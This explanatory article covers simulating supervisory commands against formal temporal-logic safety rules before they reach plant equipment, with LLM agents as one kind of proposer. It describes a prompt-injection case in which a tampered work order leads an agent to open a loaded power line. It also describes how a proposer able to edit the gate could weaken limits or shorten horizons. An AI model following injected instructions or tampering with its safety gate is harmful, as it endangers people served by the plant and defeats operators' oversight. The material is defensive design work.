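# Simulating Control Commands Against Formal Safety Rules Before They Reach Physical Equipment

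## What does it mean to simulate a command before sending it?

Operators of power grids, water works and chemical plants control their equipment by sending commands, such as to open a breaker, start a pump or hold a tank at three metres. Simulating a command before sending it means using a computer model of the equipment to predict what would happen over time, checking the prediction against a written list of safety rules, and sending the command only if the model predicts no violations. Engineers call the physical system being controlled the "plant" and the devices that change it (pumps, valves, circuit breakers) "actuators".

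A correctly formed command from an authorized sender can still do damage. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) gives the example of a software agent that receives a tampered work order to open a heavily loaded power line in order to clear a diagnostic code. The line exists, "open" is a legal instruction, and the interface accepts it. But the line's power immediately shifts to the remaining paths. This may overload one of them, or the switching may isolate part of the network.

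The same command can be safe or dangerous depending on the state of the plant. Suppose two parallel lines feed a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. At night each carries 30, so a command to disconnect one leaves the other carrying 60. At the evening peak each carries 60, so the same command leaves the other carrying 120. Protective equipment may then disconnect the overloaded line too, leaving the town without power. The calculation is easy for two lines, but several hundred require a simulator, which is a model of the plant. Many sources call this model a digital twin when live data keep it up to date.

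The gate is the component that runs this test. It receives a command from a proposer, which may be an operator, an optimisation program or an AI agent, and either releases or refuses it. If the gate refuses the command, a fallback takes over, such as leaving everything as it is. A rollout is one simulated run from the plant's estimated present state, and its horizon is the length of future time it covers. Rafy's simulator calculates only the steady flows just after the switching, so its rollout is a single step. A tank that drains over half an hour needs a half-hour horizon. Most of the rules are invariants, conditions that must hold throughout a stated period, such as no line exceeding its rating or the tank's level staying at or above two metres. A gate can also compute a run's robustness, which is the margin it leaves before breaking a rule. In the two-line example, robustness is +40 megawatts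 at night and −20 at the peak.

### The layers of plant control

In a drinking water tank, a sensor measures the water level. A regulatory controller, usually a small dedicated computer, repeatedly compares the reading with a target (the setpoint) and adjusts the inlet valve automatically. In the supervisory layer above it, people or programs choose the setpoint and decide which pumps run. Their commands are less frequent and slower than the controller's adjustments. A protective system, independent of both layers, shuts the plant down at fixed limits, whatever the other layers are doing. In process plants, this is the safety instrumented system. Relays that disconnect an overloaded line play a similar role in power grids.

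The simulation gate belongs between the supervisory layer and everything below it, because a new setpoint or switching order can usually wait a few seconds for a simulation, while a valve correction inside a fast control loop often cannot. AI systems also mostly enter at the supervisory level. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) describe a recurring arrangement in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor, changing goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast, certified controller keeps the plant stable at millisecond rates. The model's outputs pass through a safety filter before they take effect. Du and Chan base this division on what engineers can prove at present and do not treat it as a permanent limit on language models.

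The gate is needed even when the lower layer is stable, because a good controller will hold a tank at a dangerous level as steadily as at a safe one. It is also needed when there is a protective system. In the two-line example, the relay protects the line by disconnecting it, which blacks out the town.

Designers differ over how much authority the simulation should have. In Rafy's design, the gate authorises each command, and the language model has no credentials for the actuators. *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026) describes a design for particle accelerators and nuclear facilities in which the software simulates every proposed action before showing it to anyone, but only a separate, deterministic safety layer can let the action through. The second design looks more cautious because a faulty simulation cannot let an action through by itself.

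### Range checks, interlocks, monitors and acceptance tests

Plants already have several safeguards that resemble a gate. The simplest checks only the command itself. *Command Errors*, an undated guide to spacecraft operations, lists the usual checks: whether the command exists, whether it has the right number of arguments, whether each argument is of the right type and within its permitted range, and whether the mission has approved the command for use. The guide recommends running these checks on every command file as early as possible, where they take little effort and are reliable. "Open line 1" passes them all, whether it is sent at night or at the peak. In Rafy's trials, such a check stopped none of the unsafe commands, but this was because the trials were set up so that every unsafe command was well formed.

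An interlock also checks the state of the plant, and blocks an action while some fixed condition holds. For example, it might prevent line 1 from opening while line 2 is already open. At the evening peak line 2 is closed, so this interlock would allow the dangerous command. An engineer could add a second condition, that line 1 cannot open while it carries more than 50 megawatts, and for two equally loaded lines that would work as well as any simulator. In a large network, though, the safe threshold for one line depends on the flows in many others, so fixed conditions become impractical. Spacecraft teams have a similar problem. Many of their checks have the form "don't execute command X in condition Y", and according to *Command Errors*, testing for Y ranges from straightforward to impossible. The guide therefore recommends a third result besides pass and fail, for cases where the software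 has found X but could not determine Y, so that someone follows up. Interlocks still have an advantage over a gate, because they need no forecast and so a bad forecast cannot make them fail.

An ordinary monitor compares sensor readings with limits and raises an alarm when a reading crosses one. By then the remaining line is already carrying 120 megawatts. An alarm may leave plenty of time to correct a problem with a slowly filling tank, but very little with a breaker. The important difference is whether a component acts before or after a command is sent, and the word "monitor" can refer to either kind. Rafy calls the deciding component of *TwinGridShield* a runtime monitor, although it acts before the command leaves.

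Engineers also test a new controller against a simulated plant before they install it, sometimes with the same simulator that a gate would use later. This evaluates the controller in general, using situations that somebody thought of in advance, whereas a gate checks one command in the plant's current state. Spacecraft teams take an intermediate approach, validating a command file exhaustively once and then reusing it with lighter scrutiny. *Command Errors* adds the condition that the approval should come with a description of the circumstances in which the file is safe, since the approval gives little assurance outside them.

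### What "formal" means

A safety rule is formal when it is precise enough for a computer to determine from the record of a run whether the run followed it. For example, "Keep enough water in the tank" leaves "enough" to judgement, so a formal version could be "The level is at or above two metres at every moment of the next thirty minutes."

Simulating commands against formal rules sometimes comes with a proof, but the proof covers less than the safety of the whole plant. Rafy proves that no released command takes the plant outside its written limits, given three assumptions: every command goes through the gate, the actuators carry out only what the gate releases, and the simulator predicts exactly the quantities that the rules mention. The proof takes a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. Rafy states that it offers no protection against physical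 behaviour missing from the model, wrong measurements, outdated information about which lines are connected, or a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Where the practice comes from

Grid engineers have long run look-ahead studies in the control room before taking a line out of service. Spaceflight took this practice further because a distant spacecraft works through long lists of commands on its own, and radio signals can take too long to arrive for anyone to step in when a command goes wrong.

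The standard tool at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, grew out of software for the Mariner Mars 1971 orbiter. *SEQ_GEN* (Salcedo and Starbird) describes the version that JPL built in the 1990s to serve many missions. The user assembles a sequence of commands, and the program steps through it, predicts the spacecraft's state over time, and flags every broken rule on a timeline. The user then edits the sequence and the program recomputes everything, until the user is satisfied. Several of the eight rule types concern timing. They flag a condition that lasts too long or not long enough, occurs too many times, or arises before some other state has lasted long enough. The last type could require, for instance, that a heater run for twenty minutes before an instrument starts. SEQ_GEN informs users but leaves the decision to them, so it is a rehearsal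 tool and not quite a gate. *Verifying command sequences for satellite systems* (Peters and Ramanna, 1992), also from JPL, specifies a checker whose flight rules are statements in a timed logic, which is close to how engineers write such rules for plants today.

More detailed models cost more money. *Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling*, about a NASA Mars lander, reports that missions often simplify their models for this reason. Earlier models at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory assumed that the command sequences were already on board the spacecraft. The InSight team was the first at the laboratory to also simulate sending the files.

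Rehearsal also has a human drawback. *Command Errors* warns that a check with many false alarms trains people to dismiss them. In its example, from the Curiosity rover's Mars Science Laboratory mission, warnings that a sequence was meant for the wrong software version were false before an upgrade of the rover's software but true afterward.

In 1988 the Soviet Union lost Phobos 1, a spacecraft bound for Mars and its moon Phobos, after controllers sent a command without the usual test on the ground. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), the controllers meant to switch on a gamma-ray instrument on 29 August, but a programming error produced a command that turned off the orientation system. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun, the spacecraft lost power, and it was silent at the next scheduled contact on 2 September. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission* traces the error to a missing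 digit in a large batch of commands. It adds that procedure required testing the code on the ground, but nobody did because the prototype spacecraft was not running at the time. NASA's history does not mention the skipped test.

The spacecraft's design made matters worse. RussianSpaceWeb adds that, by some accounts, the faulty command started a routine meant only for pre-launch testing, which ended by switching off the orientation system. Engineers had not had time to erase the routine. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman objected to a report in *Science* that blamed the accident on "malignant bad luck". He argued that people make mistakes as predictably as radio links pick up noise, so designers who protect a signal against noise should also protect a command language against typing errors.

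A trial on the prototype would probably have exposed the mistake, if the prototype contained the same leftover routine. But the procedure did not prevent commands from being sent while the prototype was out of action. A gate on the only path to the actuators would have held them back.

The most recent use of simulation is to check commands written by language models. Rafy lists five such systems for power grids, four of which can carry out actions. The publications on three of those four report no deterministic check of an action's physical effect before release, and the fourth, Grid-Agent, relies on a sandbox. Similar agents have begun to appear in process plants. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a document the model reads, such as the work order in Rafy's example, can act as an instruction. A gate does not have to detect the injection, because it evaluates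 only what the command would do to the plant, not where the command came from. It therefore cannot determine whether a command has a legitimate purpose.

### The two conditions

Even if no command can bypass the simulation check, the check's value depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the plant's behavior and how completely the rules cover the plant's hazards.

A simulator error that makes a command look safer than it is can cause a false acceptance, the release of a command that breaks a rule in the real plant. An error in the other direction can cause a false refusal, which blocks a safe command. Designers can add a safety margin, an extra distance from the limit that the gate requires, but it protects only against errors of about the size they expected. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars in 1999 after ground teams had sent figures in pound-seconds without converting them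 to newton-seconds. According to *Beyond Earth*, the plan was to pass 140 to 150 kilometres above the surface. The orbiter came in at about 57 kilometres and broke up in the atmosphere. A simulation that used the same unconverted figures would not have revealed the error.

A gap in the safety rules can let a harmful command through even when the simulation is perfect. In June 1985, Soviet controllers sent a recovery command to the Vega 1 spacecraft, which had lost its orientation. Venera 16, a Soviet probe orbiting Venus, received on the same frequency. The command made it search for a star to steer by, which used up the last of its propellant. The command was right for Vega 1, so a check using a perfect simulation of Vega 1 would have approved it unless the rules also covered other spacecraft on the same frequency. NASA notes that the controllers did not consider this a great loss because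 Venera 16 had already finished its main mission.

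## How is a rule such as "the level must stay above two metres for the next half hour" written and checked?

Such rules are often written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. The computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004 as a way to check simulated runs automatically. Their paper *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* applies it to designs for electronic chips, which engineers test mainly by simulation. STL also works for a water tank because a rollout of the tank, like a chip simulation, produces a list of values over time.

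The building blocks of an STL rule are predicates, which compare a quantity with a number. If h is the water level in metres, h ≥ 2 is a predicate, and at each moment it is either true or false. Two operators extend a predicate over time:

- G[a,b] φ ("always") is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ ("eventually") is true at time t if φ is true at one or more moments from t + a to t + b.

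Here φ stands for a predicate or another rule, so operators can nest. A run satisfies a rule if the rule is true at time 0, the start of the run. With time in minutes, the water-level rule is G[0,30] (h ≥ 2).

The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" build larger rules from simpler ones, with their ordinary logical meaning. STL also has an "until" operator, U. For example, "the drain valve stays shut until the level reaches 2.5 metres, which must happen within ten minutes" becomes (valve shut) U[0,10] (h ≥ 2.5).

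### A tank and two pump stops

A tank has a floor area of 50 square metres and holds water 3.0 metres deep. Consumers draw 0.05 cubic metres per second and the pumps supply the same amount, so the level is steady. A proposer asks to stop one pump for 30 minutes, which would cut the inflow to 0.02 cubic metres per second. The tank would lose 0.03 cubic metres per second, or 1.8 per minute. Spread over the floor area, that loss would lower the level by 0.036 metres per minute.

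After 30 minutes the level is 3.0 − 30 × 0.036 = 1.92 metres. It drops below two metres after about 27.8 minutes, so G[0,30] (h ≥ 2) is false and the gate refuses the command. If the proposer asks for 25 minutes instead, the level falls to 2.10 metres and stays there, because restarting the pump brings the inflow back to 0.05. The rule is then true and the gate allows the command.

The constant outflow is a simplification, since a tank that drains by gravity empties faster when it is fuller. STLmc's *Two Networked Watertank Systems*, a test case for STL software, uses a similar simplification, in which the water level rises at a constant rate while a pump is on and falls at a constant rate while it is off.

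### Robustness

A true-or-false answer does not distinguish a command that misses the limit by a centimetre from one that empties the tank. Robustness does. The usual citation for its definition in STL is Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, although other researchers had proposed similar measures a few years earlier. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the definition piece by piece, so that software can compute the robustness of any rule from the robustness of its parts:

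| Part of the rule | Its robustness |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 2, at one moment | h − 2 |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest robustness of φ during the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest robustness of φ during the interval |

For G[0,30] (h ≥ 2), the robustness is the lowest level during the half hour minus two metres. It is −0.08 metres for the 30-minute stop and +0.10 metres for the 25-minute stop.

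*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) describes two useful properties of robustness. The first is that a run satisfies the rule if its robustness is positive and breaks it if the robustness is negative. The second is that if a run has a robustness of +0.10, every other run that stays less than 0.10 away from it at all times also satisfies the rule. The real level could therefore be nine centimetres below the simulated one for the whole half hour, and the 25-minute stop would still be safe. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a related result, that an error in the signal shifts the robustness by at most a fixed multiple of the error's size, which is one for the tank rule. A gate can therefore use a minimum robustness as its safety margin.

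A robustness of exactly zero is ambiguous. A level whose lowest point is exactly 2.00 metres satisfies "at or above two metres" but breaks "above two metres", and the robustness is zero in both cases. A gate that requires a small positive value avoids the problem.

Robustness also depends only on the worst moment. A level that dips to 1.92 metres for one second has the same robustness, −0.08, as one that stays at 1.92 metres for twenty minutes. Bartocci and colleagues describe alternatives that average over the window or measure how far events could shift in time. In the tank example, the 25-minute stop could overrun by 2.8 minutes before the level reached two metres, and an operator may find that more informative than a margin of ten centimetres.

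### Three readings of a minimum level

An instruction such as "hold two metres over the next half hour" has at least three possible meanings: the level must never drop below two metres, it may do so briefly, or it only has to be back at two metres by a deadline. The right reading depends on the hazard. If a pump at the tank's outlet would suck in air below two metres, even a short dip could damage it. If the water is a reserve for firefighting, the operator might accept a few minutes below the limit. If the town needs the water for the morning peak, the level has to be back at two metres when the peak begins.

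Suppose that after the 30-minute stop the pumps run harder and supply 0.08 cubic metres per second, so that the level rises at 0.036 metres per minute. The level then follows this course:

| Minute | 0 | 25 | 27.8 | 30 | 32.2 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (m) | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.46 |

It is below two metres for about 4.4 minutes. With an allowance of three minutes and a deadline at minute 35, the readings disagree:

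| Reading | Formula | Robustness (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never below two metres | G[0,30] (h ≥ 2) | −0.08 | fails |
| Below for no longer than three minutes | G[0,30] F[0,3] (h ≥ 2) | −0.03 | fails |
| Back by minute 35, and still there until minute 45 | G[35,45] (h ≥ 2) | +0.10 | holds |

The second formula requires every three-minute stretch that starts within the half hour to include a moment at or above two metres. The level breaks this formula because it gets no higher than 1.974 metres in the worst stretch, from minute 28.5 to minute 31.5. With an allowance of five minutes, the formula would hold, because the worst stretch would start and end at 2.01 metres. The second formula is not always stricter than the third, since a two-minute dip just after minute 35 would break the third but not the second.

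Rules like the second are common. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) present a software library for checking STL rules and try it on a simulated incubator for tempeh, a fermented soybean food. One of their rules requires that whenever the temperature drops below its minimum, it returns to that minimum within a stated time. When they simulated someone opening the lid, the box stayed cold for too long and the software detected the violation.

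The second formula still allows the level to stay below two metres for almost three minutes, reach the limit for an instant and drop again, repeatedly. To prevent this, an engineer can require each recovery to last ten minutes. The rule then says that, at every moment of the half hour, if h < 2, then F[0,3] G[0,10] (h ≥ 2). Maler and Ničković use the same pattern for a circuit whose signal must settle within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay settled for at least 300.

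The deadline reading is also easy to get wrong. The obvious formula, F[0,35] (h ≥ 2), is useless here because the tank starts at 3.0 metres, so the formula is true at minute 0 whatever happens next. F[0,35] G[0,10] (h ≥ 2) has the same problem, because the first ten minutes of the pump stop already satisfy it. Both are valid STL, so software will accept them without a warning.

Each formula also sets a minimum length for the rollout: 30, 33 and 45 minutes for the three in the table. The result of a shorter rollout depends on the convention used. Bartocci and colleagues count "always" as true unless the available data contain a violation, so a ten-minute rollout of the 30-minute stop would end at 2.64 metres and pass. A gate should therefore reject any rollout shorter than its rules require.

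### What happens between time steps

A simulator usually records the level at separate moments and omits what happens in between. Suppose the proposer asks for a 28-minute stop followed by the same fast refill, and the simulator records the level every five minutes. The recorded level is 2.10 metres at minute 25 and 2.06 metres at minute 30, which gives a robustness of +0.06. But the lowest level, at minute 28, is 1.992 metres, eight millimetres below the limit.

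Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, give a condition for trusting a check made only on recorded samples. Their rules are written in MITL, a close relative of STL. The engineer works out the most that the quantity can change during one time step. If the robustness of the samples is greater than that, the continuous run also satisfies the rule.

The tank's level changes by at most 0.036 metres per minute, or 0.18 metres between samples taken five minutes apart. The 28-minute stop has a recorded robustness of only +0.06, so its apparent pass does not establish that the rule held between samples. The 25-minute stop is safe, but its robustness of +0.10 does not meet the condition either. With one-minute steps, the level can change by only 0.036 metres between samples, so the 25-minute stop meets the condition. The 28-minute stop now fails because minute 28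 is one of the samples.

The theorem also requires the check to extend an "always" window by one time step at each end, and the steps to be short compared with the windows in the rule. If the steps are too long, a window might contain no samples, and "always" would be true by default. When the robustness is too small, the theorem can't establish whether the rule is satisfied or violated. Fainekos and Pappas suggest using shorter steps, or adjusting the step during the run according to the robustness.

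They also acknowledge that their bound can be overcautious. The bound applies to the whole run, so one fast event makes it large everywhere. One-minute steps suit the level of a large tank but could miss the pressure surge after a valve slams shut, which can be over in seconds. The theorem covers only what happens between samples, and the samples themselves must be correct. In their example with a simulated control system, Fainekos and Pappas assume that the simulation is accurate.

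### Several rules at once

Most plants need more than one rule. Joining the rules with "and" produces a single rule whose robustness is the lowest of the individual values. Suppose the tank's level must also stay at or below 4.5 metres to prevent overflow. The 25-minute stop has a robustness of +0.10 for the lower limit and +1.50 for the upper one, so the combined value is +0.10.

This becomes a problem when the rules use different units. If the level rule has a robustness of +0.10 metres and a pressure rule has a robustness of +0.5 bar, the level has the lower number and appears closer to its limit. If the engineer measures the level in centimetres, its robustness becomes 10, and the pressure appears closer. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that the standard definition of robustness has this limitation, and suggest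 converting every quantity to a unit-free scale based on its known operating range. The tank operates between 2.0 and 4.5 metres, so 0.10 metres is 4% of its range. If the pressure operates over a range of 5 bar, 0.5 bar is 10% of its range, so the level is closer to its limit.

A gate needs the conversion only if it requires a minimum margin or compares two commands. For a simple pass or fail, the sign of the combined value is correct in any units. Bartocci and colleagues give conditions with no number in them, such as "the bypass valve is shut", a robustness of plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. A shut valve then never affects the combined value, and an open one always makes the command fail.

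Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues note in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that languages for such rules vary widely in what they can express. According to Chalupa and colleagues, STL cannot express the rule that a signal must return to its earlier value within ten time steps after a large disturbance. STL compares signals with fixed numbers and cannot store a value from earlier in the run. A gate can partly work around this because it knows the plant's state when the rollout begins. If the level is 3.0 metres at that point, the gate can replace "the level must return to where it is now" with "the level must return to 3.0 metres". This does not help with a disturbance that begins partway through the rollout, and Chalupa and colleagues use a more expressive logic for such cases.

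Engineers do not have to write the formulas by hand. Tumova and colleagues mention tools that accept structured English, and recent work that uses language models to translate ordinary sentences. But when a sentence is ambiguous, the formula captures only one of its readings. Running the formula on a few traces with known answers, like the one above, is an easy way to find out which one.

### How long a check takes

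Checking a finished run requires little computing. The software works from the inside of the formula outwards. For G[0,30] F[0,3] (h ≥ 2), it calculates h − 2 at every sample, then the highest value over the three minutes starting at each sample, and then the lowest of those results over the half hour. Bartocci and colleagues show that for any STL formula the time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Proving that a plant satisfies a rule in every possible run is much harder. For STL the problem is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, so no program can solve every case. This is a good reason for a gate to check one predicted run at a time.

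Thomsen and colleagues timed MSTLO on a laptop. The incubator rule, which has the same form as the second reading of the tank rule, took 0.33 microseconds per sample. The Python library RTAMT took 4.3 microseconds in its version for evenly spaced samples and 38 in its version for irregular ones. A 33-minute rollout with one sample per second has about 2,000 samples, so the check would take about 0.7 milliseconds with MSTLO and 75 with the slower version of RTAMT. *SENTIL* (2026) reports times for whole recordings of about 6 milliseconds for the SENTIL tool, 34 for the MATLAB toolbox Breach and 2,200 for RTAMT in Python.

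Any of these would be fast enough for a pump command that can wait a few seconds. The simulation is more likely to cause a delay. Bartocci and colleagues mention single simulations that run for minutes or hours, and recommend stopping a run as soon as it breaks a rule. The rollout of the 30-minute pump stop could then end just before minute 28. This saves time only on commands that the gate refuses, because confirming that an "always" rule holds requires simulating the whole window.

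Stopping early also leaves the final robustness unknown. MSTLO can instead report a range of possible values while the run is in progress. After 25 minutes of the pump stop, for example, the robustness can be at most +0.10 but could still end up lower. Computing the range can be slow. On one nested test rule, it took 469 microseconds per sample, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary calculation.

### Bounded rules and invariant sets

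The rule G[0,30] (h ≥ 2) does not constrain the level after 30 minutes. Suppose the tank starts at 3.2 metres and a command cuts the inflow to 0.02 cubic metres per second indefinitely. After 30 minutes the level is 2.12 metres, so the command passes with a robustness of +0.12. Just over three minutes later, the level would drop below two metres. The check was correct, but someone has to raise the inflow before then to keep the level from dropping that low.

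Control engineers often use "invariant" in a stricter sense than a condition that holds for half an hour. An invariant set is a set of states that the plant never leaves once inside. The levels at or above two metres form an invariant set if the inflow always at least matches the outflow, because the level cannot fall. They do not form one if the inflow can stay at 0.02, because a tank at 2.10 metres would then leave the set in less than three minutes. Whether a set is invariant therefore depends on how the operators run the pumps as well as on the levels.

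STL can express the permanent rule as G (h ≥ 2), with no end time. A finite rollout can show that the plant breaks this rule, but not that the plant will always keep it. Thomsen and colleagues exclude such rules from MSTLO and advise that a long enough window is enough in practice.

A guarantee for all time needs a proof about the plant model. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition between programs that attempt such proofs, among other tasks. Their new water network benchmark requires the tank level to stay within its bounds for all time. Because consumption is random, the programs try to prove a probability of staying safe. One of them, PRoTECT, searches for a barrier certificate. In the simplest case, with no randomness, this is a function of the plant's state that is low wherever the plant might start, high in every unsafe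 state, and unable to rise as the plant runs. Finding such a function proves, without simulating any runs, that the plant can't reach an unsafe state. These methods still work mostly on small models. Eleven of the twelve established benchmarks in the competition's overview have at most eleven continuously varying quantities.

The same idea can supply a condition to enforce at every moment. For the tank, the condition could be that the level must never fall faster than 0.36 × (h − 2) metres per minute. At 3.0 metres the limit is 0.36 metres per minute, ten times the rate caused by the pump stop. At 2.10 metres the limit equals the rate caused by the pump stop, 0.036 metres per minute, so the inflow has to increase from there. At 2.00 metres no fall is allowed. *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Fawn and Scheutz, 2025) uses a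 condition of this type to keep a simulated robot arm away from obstacles on a table. The software lets through any proposed movement that meets the condition and replaces any other with the closest movement that does.

This method needs no half-hour forecast, but it assumes that the actuators respond immediately. If the pump takes ten minutes to restart, acting at 2.10 metres is too late, because the level will have dropped to 1.74 metres by the time the pump is running. A rollout that included the restart delay would reveal the problem before the pump stopped.

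## How does the gate decide whether to release a command?

Simulating the command and checking the rules is only the middle of the decision. Before that, the gate has to establish what the command is, whether the proposer may give it, and what state the plant is in. Afterwards, it has to make sure that the result still applies. In outline:

The gate first parses the message into a command, then runs a series of checks. It refuses the command as "unknown command" if it is not in the vocabulary, as "no authority" if the proposer may not give it at that time, and as "out of range" if it contains a value outside the permitted range.

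    state  = latest estimate of the plant, with its time,
             plus released commands still in progress
    run    = simulate(state, command, horizon)
    broken = rules whose robustness in run is below the margin
    if broken is not empty:                  refuse, naming broken

    if state is too old or has changed:      refuse "stale"
    release

on any error:    refuse
in every case:   record the decision, then act on it
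```

The gate runs the quick checks first and refuses the command if any check fails. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in *ADMITBench*, a framework for judging the actions that language models propose for industrial plants. An action that fails any safety check gets no overall score, so a good simulated outcome cannot make up for missing authority. They also want reports to distinguish the first failed check from the full list of failures, because a proposal can have several unrelated faults. A gate that stops at the first failure avoids running a simulation, but the proposer may fix one fault and then be refused for another.

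### Parsing, authority and ranges

Parsing turns the proposer's message into one of a small set of commands. Rafy's gate accepts four: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a share of the load at one point, or do nothing. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), language-model agents respond to faults in a simulated chemical plant. They can change a controller's setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. They can't request that a controller be retuned or a shutdown limit moved, because the set has no command for either. A small set of commands also makes it easier to build a simulator that covers all of them.

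The gate's parser should reject anything it does not recognise. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a gate for factory cells that refuses any message with an unfamiliar field. If the gate instead ignored an unsupported request for reduced speed as a fallback, the machine would run at full speed.

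Authority depends on the proposer, the command and the condition of the plant. Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority for a language model: it may only advise, it may propose limited actions for a person to approve, or it may act within a fixed vocabulary and operating range. The level can drop during an incident, for instance if sensors become unreliable, and the model cannot raise it by arguing that the situation requires it. In the strictest versions of OperAItor, authority also depends on the plant's mode, and agents may no longer change setpoints after an emergency shutdown. Those versions also require the agent to cite measurements from a trusted record, and they do not accept its own diagnosis of the fault as evidence.

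Some commands need a person's agreement. Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, scores each action by its cost and its physical danger. Low-scoring actions go ahead at once, operations staff have 30 seconds to veto medium-scoring ones, and high-scoring ones need digital signatures from two managers. The plant keeps changing while people decide.

### The snapshot, the rollout and the rules

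The gate then takes a snapshot, a fixed copy of the estimated state, and runs the simulation on the copy. Besides sensor readings, the snapshot should include which equipment is running, which faults are active, and which earlier commands are still taking effect.

In OperAItor, the rollout covers 30 minutes, and every fault active at the start persists throughout. The rollout leaves out all later scheduled events, including the end of a fault, so approval never depends on a broken pump recovering soon.

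The simplest test requires each rule to hold with a minimum robustness. Vyas and Mercangöz add a comparison with doing nothing. They scale each quantity so that its margin is 1 at the normal operating point and 0 at the protective limit. Their gate refuses a command if its rollout crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin in that rollout is more than 0.2 below the smallest margin in a second rollout without the command.

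In the water tank example, the normal level is 3.0 metres and the limit is 2.0. Stopping the pump for 25 minutes would reduce the margin to 0.10, whereas without the command it would stay at 1. This gate would therefore refuse the stop, even though the level would never drop below the limit. The comparison is strict when the plant is running normally. If the plant is already deteriorating, the margin also shrinks in the run without the command, so the gate can allow the agent commands it would otherwise refuse.

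If the tank is going to drop below two metres whatever anyone does, a pass-or-fail gate will reject every command, including one that would slow the fall. Another version of OperAItor therefore ranks the proposals when none of them restores normal operation, and can release the best one if it improves on doing nothing. It ranks a late shutdown above an early one. This is more useful in an emergency, but it means a command can be released even if its rollout broke a rule.

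### The release rule and its proof

Rafy states the release rule as a formula. In slightly different notation, it is:

release(x, a) = [a is a valid command] × [f(x, a) is in S]

Here x is the estimated state of the plant, a is the command, and f is the simulator, so f(x, a) is the predicted state after the command. The safe set S contains every state that satisfies all the written rules. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The gate releases the command only if the product is 1, which requires both statements to be true.

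For Rafy's power grid, a state is in S if the network is in one piece, the flow calculation has a solution, every line is within its rating, every generator is within its limits, and the disconnected load is within its allowances. For the tank, f(x, a) would be a half-hour run, and S would contain all runs that satisfy G[0,30] (h ≥ 2).

Rafy's Proposition 1 is the guarantee mentioned earlier: no released command takes the plant outside S if every command passes through the gate, the actuators obey only the gate, and the simulator is exact for the quantities in the rules. The proof has four steps:

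1. Take any command that an actuator carries out. Because there is no way around the gate, the gate must have released it.
2. The gate releases a command only if the product is 1, so the predicted state is in S.
3. The simulator is exact, so the real state has the same values as the predicted one for every quantity in the rules.
4. Those quantities alone determine whether a state is in S. The real state is therefore in S as well.

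The same argument works for half-hour runs, but the assumptions become harder to meet.

The assumption that every request passes through the gate, which security engineers call "complete mediation", is realistic only for supervisory commands. In almost any plant, regulatory controllers adjust valves all the time and the protective system can shut equipment down without going through the gate. The simulator therefore has to include the controllers and automatic shutdowns, as OperAItor's does, because they affect what happens after the command.

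The assumption about the actuators rules out unauthorised movements, such as someone starting a pump from a local panel, but it does not guarantee that a released command works. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate a vent valve that can open only a fifth of the way, whatever signal it receives from the controller or the protective system. If the gate's simulator models such a valve as opening fully, its prediction is wrong, so this failure violates the assumption about the simulator.

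No simulator is exact, but the proof still works if the error has a known limit and the gate requires a robustness greater than that limit. For a half-hour rollout, the limit has to cover changes in consumption, other commands that take effect during the half hour, and errors in the starting state. Rafy therefore counts the state estimate among the components that the guarantee relies on, together with the gate, the network model, the rules and the access controls for the actuators.

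The proposition applies only to released commands. If consumption rises and nobody proposes starting another pump, the tank can run dry even though every decision the gate made was correct.

### Credentials and control of the gate

Complete mediation requires that the proposer have no way to reach the actuators except through the gate. This is why the language model in Rafy's design has no actuator credentials. If it had them, a tampered work order could lead it to open a line directly, no matter how accurate the simulator was.

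The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, uses a similar separation. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) describes the facility's OSPREY software, in which language models write code as text in an isolated environment and never contact the control system directly. The resulting scripts run behind network gateways. Every change they make passes through one interface, which checks the target against an approved list and limits the size and frequency of changes. These checks examine the command itself without simulating its effects, but a simulation gate would also need every change to pass through a single path.

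Commands must also stay blocked when the gate fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, warns against a controller that carries out the model's raw command when the checking program crashes. Its gate refuses ordinary commands if the state is out of date, a field is missing or the checker produces an error.

A proposer that can edit the gate could get an unsafe command released without credentials. It could change a limit or the safety margin, or shorten the horizon so that the rollout ends before the violation. In ADMITBench, the plant's profile or the evaluator's settings fix the minimum horizon, so the system under evaluation can't shorten it to leave out delayed consequences.

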